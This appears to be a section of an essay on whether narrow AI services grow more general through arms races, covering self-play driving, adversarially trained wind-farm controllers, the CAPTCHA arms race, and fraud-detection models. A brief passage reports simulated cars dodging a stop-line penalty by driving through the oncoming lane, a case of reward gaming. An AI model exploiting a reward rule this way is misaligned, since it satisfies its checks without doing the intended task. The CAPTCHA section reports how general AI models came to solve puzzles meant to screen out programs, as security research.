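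An attempt to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu ran into this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes 63 scenes in which a car behind a stop line on a side road met a car on the main road. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies could sort out who went first without the line, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

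Some cars also avoided the simulator's penalty for crossing a red stop line by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, since it covered only the lane entering the junction. On CARLA's test routes, the two networks from Tartu scored 30 and 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. They were a tenth of the size and had trained on 630 and 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500. Their failure suggests that the Apple result depends on scale and on details of the simulator, but doesn't refute it.

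Researchers are now trying to bring self-play closer to real driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) replaces lists of nearby objects with camera-like images. PlusAI (2026), which makes self-driving software for trucks, uses self-play in its product, but a separate safety layer checks every proposed path for collisions before the truck takes it.

Gigaflow's driver is the clearest case in this section of a service that became more general through training. One network learned to handle different vehicles, unfamiliar maps and unfamiliar drivers. But it learned only to drive, and nobody tested it on anything else.

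### A wind farm with false readings

Gigaflow's drivers were sometimes reckless, but none was rewarded for causing a crash. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller against an opponent that was rewarded when the controller failed. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the wind that reaches the rear one, but turning the front turbine slightly can steer the slow air aside and raise the total output.

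The adversary falsifies the controller's readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, within fixed limits. It can shift the wind direction by up to 10 degrees, for example. The controller's reward is its percentage gain over turbines that simply face the wind, and the adversary's reward is the negative of that. Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

- **Latest adversary only.** Each new controller trained against the newest adversary, which had trained against the previous controller.
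- **All past adversaries.** Each new controller met every earlier adversary and ordinary random noise, all equally often.
- **Simultaneous self-play.** Both sides learned at the same time.

The best controller was trained against only the latest adversary, which is surprising because archives of past opponents had helped Nolfi and Floreano's robots and reduced forgetting in StarCraft. Even in its worst match-up, this controller produced 7.9% more power than turbines that face the wind, while a controller trained only on random noise lost 39% in its worst match-up.

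But the winner was the seventh controller in its series, which the researchers picked because it had the best average. The sixth could no longer handle ordinary noise, and the ninth could no longer handle accurate readings. In nearly every round, the controllers trained against all past adversaries did best in both of these everyday conditions. Quick and colleagues also warn that training again from different random starting points would almost certainly give different results. The study is decent evidence for training against an adversary, but weak evidence for any particular way of choosing one.

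They also tested a hand-designed controller that chooses turbine angles by running its own simulation of the farm. It is designed so that false readings can't make it perform worse than turbines that face the wind. This simple limit on its actions protected it from the 39% loss without any learning from the adversary.

The trained controllers became more robust to false readings, but each round also partly re-specialised them. The whole contest took place at wind speeds between 6 and 7 metres per second, without turbulence, so it did little to encourage broader learning.

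### From warped letters to tokens

Websites have fought an arms race for more than twenty years over CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell people from programs. In 2003, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined one as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs can't. They saw a benefit whether the test worked or someone defeated it, because defeating it would solve a useful problem in AI.

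Even a modest gap between the pass rates of people and programs would be enough, because a website can repeat the test. If people pass 90% of the time and programs 10%, requiring two passes in a row admits 81% of people and only 1% of programs. The plan was to switch to another specialised kind of problem whenever programs learned to solve the current one.

The first common tests asked people to read distorted text. By 2014, Google's own AI could read even the hardest kind with 99.8% accuracy (Shet, 2014, *Are you a robot?*). Google's reCAPTCHA service switched to a checkbox, and background software judged how the visitor behaved before, during and after the click. Only visitors whose behavior left doubt got a puzzle, such as picking out all the photos of cats.

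Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared them with the best published attacks:

| Test | People: accuracy | People: seconds | Programs: accuracy | Programs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 9–15 | 99.8% | under 1 |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 71–85% | 3–5 | 100% | 1.4 |
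| reCAPTCHA images | 81% | 15–26 | 85% | 17.5 |
| hCAPTCHA images | 71–81% | 18–32 | 98% | 14.9 |

The figures for people reading text are rough because they measure how often at least two of three people typed the same answer, including capitals. Once programs do better than people on a type of puzzle, requiring several in a row increases the programs' advantage. Two reCAPTCHA image puzzles in a row, for example, would admit about 66% of people and 72% of programs.

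Puzzles also drive people away. In a follow-up with 574 participants, 30% quit before the end, even though they were being paid. Some attackers pay people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles, so even a puzzle that no program could solve wouldn't keep them out. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of over 3,600 users of a university's website, concluded that websites should stop using the version of reCAPTCHA with image puzzles.

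In 2024, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer solved 100% of reCAPTCHAv2's image puzzles (*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*), compared with 68–71% in earlier work. They used YOLO, an existing family of image-recognition networks. Better AI did solve the puzzles, but much of it came from research unrelated to CAPTCHAs, so the hope of 2003 was only half fulfilled.

General-purpose models took a little longer to do well on CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested them on 20 kinds of puzzle, and all did far worse than people, who solved 93.3%. In December, *COGNITION* (2025) reported an average of 42.3% on the first try, with different models and puzzles. Six months later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, although it solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that require clicking icons in the right order. The next best, Gemini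 3.1 Pro, averaged 73.8%.

These tests used different puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but general models clearly improved fast. They still did worse on cluttered pages, and even worse when their clicks and drags had to look like a plausible way of solving the puzzle, though stronger models have come out since.

By then, websites were already changing how they test visitors. In April 2026, Zhen's *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* announced a broader service, citing the rise of AI agents. The service mostly works in the background, giving each visitor a risk score. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* describes a new challenge that uses a QR code, which presumably tests whether the visitor has a phone rather than any mental skill.

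The service also tries to identify AI agents, because some are now welcome, such as a program that buys shoes for its owner. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are therefore developing anonymous tokens to show that a visitor is legitimate, whether it is a person or an authorised program. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* says the tokens should replace both CAPTCHAs and forced logins.

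The designers of the puzzles kept replacing one narrow test with another and never produced a general test of whether a user was human. Once programs caught up, the designers began asking for credentials instead.

### Fraud detectors and the models that replace them

A shop can't ask customers to solve a puzzle at every card payment, so fraud detectors have always worked in the background. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes a Visa system that scores each payment in under 100 milliseconds. The system uses neural networks and boosted decision trees, which are long series of small flowcharts, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

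Such systems look for signs like a burst of payments or a shop in an unusual place. When thieves change their methods, the owner can add new signs and retrain. Stripe, another payment company, also lets shops add their own rules on top of its risk score. These changes re-specialise the system each time, much as CAPTCHA designers switched from one kind of puzzle to another.

In the past few years, payment companies have started building much broader models. They first train a network on ordinary transactions, much as language models train on text, and then adapt it to particular jobs. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) used about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. Another model, PRAGMA, learned by filling in hidden parts of 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers. According to *CADENCE* (2026), PRAGMA's developers adapted the same network to fraud detection, credit scoring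 and estimating how much a customer will be worth.

This transfer has limits. PRAGMA improved only modestly at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, and making the network a hundred times larger hardly helped.

The most direct evidence on fraud comes from Antom, a payment brand of Ant International. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) reports that the company's new model cut the loss rate by 37.88% compared with the boosted-tree model already in use, when both could intervene in 0.5% of payments. Adapting the new model to another line of business worked 34.5% better than training the same kind of network from scratch. Both figures are the company's own. The model combines payment histories, links between accounts and signs chosen for each business, so the improvement may come as much from richer data as from breadth.

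*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes how a lender replaced its boosted-tree credit-scoring model with a large transaction model for all its customers in one market, over 100 million people. The switch brought as much improvement as a typical year of upgrades, though the new model still uses the old one's hand-designed inputs.

These models' broad knowledge of how people spend comes mostly from the records of honest customers, not from years of fighting thieves. Thieves gave the companies a reason to want a better detector.

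### Why defenders stay narrow

Delay makes it hard to learn from real opponents. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a language-model agent on 16,140 payments that earlier checks had let through, 813 of them fraudulent. The test could include only payments old enough for the outcome to be known. If confirming fraud took 60 days and thieves dropped each trick after 30, a detector trained on confirmed fraud would keep learning tricks that were no longer in use.

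A bank that can't retrain its fraud detector in time gains more from one that can recognise new tricks without retraining. But the delay that prevents timely retraining also holds back the feedback needed to train such a detector. The bank may also never find out which of the payments it blocked were honest.

**Computing time** limits how much a detector can consider. Visa's large model uses at most 512 past transactions per cardholder, to keep the computation predictable. A detector that simulated a thief's next few moves would have to do so within a fraction of a second for every payment, whereas AlphaZero could spend far longer on a single move.

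**False alarms** mean that even a well-informed bank should let some fraud through. Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, a successful fraud costs the bank L, and stopping an honest customer costs c. Stopping the payment is worthwhile only if

p·L > (1 − p)·c

or in other words if p is greater than c/(L + c). If a fraud costs $100 and a false alarm costs $5, the bank should stop only payments that are more than 4.8% likely to be fraudulent. A thief whose payments look 97% honest will get through, and the bank is right to let them. Zhen makes the same point about websites, in a remark quoted by InfoQ (2026): "friction kills conversion", meaning that obstacles cost sales.

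This resembles the bacteria whose broad resistance slowed their growth, except that here honest customers bear much of the cost.

**Attackers need only a profitable gap.** An attack is worth repeating if

s·v > k

where s is the chance that one attempt succeeds, v is what a success is worth and k is the cost of an attempt. Say a fake account sells for 5 cents and each attempt costs 1 cent. The attack pays whenever it succeeds more than 20% of the time. A better puzzle that cuts the success rate from 90% to 45% is a real achievement for the defender, but the attacker still makes money. Attackers can also retry. A program that solves a puzzle 42% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries about 80% of the time.

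Now suppose the website charges 5 cents to open an account. Each attempt then costs 6 cents, so even a program that solves every puzzle loses money. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test's original premise similarly, as a task that takes a person little effort and software a lot. Once software can do the task easily, the website needs another way to make attacks expensive. Identity checks and limits on the number of attempts can both do this, because the attacker then needs more stolen identities or more devices. Raising the attacker's costs is often a better investment than building a smarter defence, because it doesn't require the defender to understand the attacker any better.

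### Buying generality

The main force in the other direction is that general-purpose models are now cheap enough for both sides to use. An attacker once needed a separate solver for each kind of CAPTCHA, but Song and colleagues' best model could handle ten kinds. A general model can still be poor value, as in *Open CaptchaWorld*, where the most expensive model cost $94.60 to test and solved only 5% of the puzzles. But the attacker no longer has to build a solver, and can switch to a better model when one appears.

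Defenders save money in a similar way. A bank might never train a network on billions of transactions for fraud detection alone, but it can spread the cost across fraud detection, credit scoring and other jobs. This weakens Drexler's argument that optimising for one task removes whatever the task doesn't need. A company may run its fraud detector on a model with many unneeded abilities because that is cheaper than building a model without them, just as a plumber may buy a mass-produced van with a radio and a passenger seat because a van without them would cost more.

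A narrow service can become general in two ways. Gigaflow's driver learned its skills during training by driving in traffic made up of copies of itself. The lender replaced its old credit model, which had learned nothing new, with a broader one. From the outside, both can look like a service that gradually became more capable, but only Gigaflow's case is evidence about what an arms race does to a system.

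To find out whether fighting fraud gives a detector general ability, researchers could keep training one network against thieves who adapt, and test it at intervals on another task, such as spotting fake insurance claims. These payment studies instead compared different models, or the same model on different jobs.

The difference also matters for anyone trying to keep services narrow. Restricting how a detector trains won't help if its owner can later replace it with a general model. But the owner can still restrict what the new model is allowed to do. A model that can only return a risk score has far fewer ways to cause harm than one that can also move money, however much it has learned about people.
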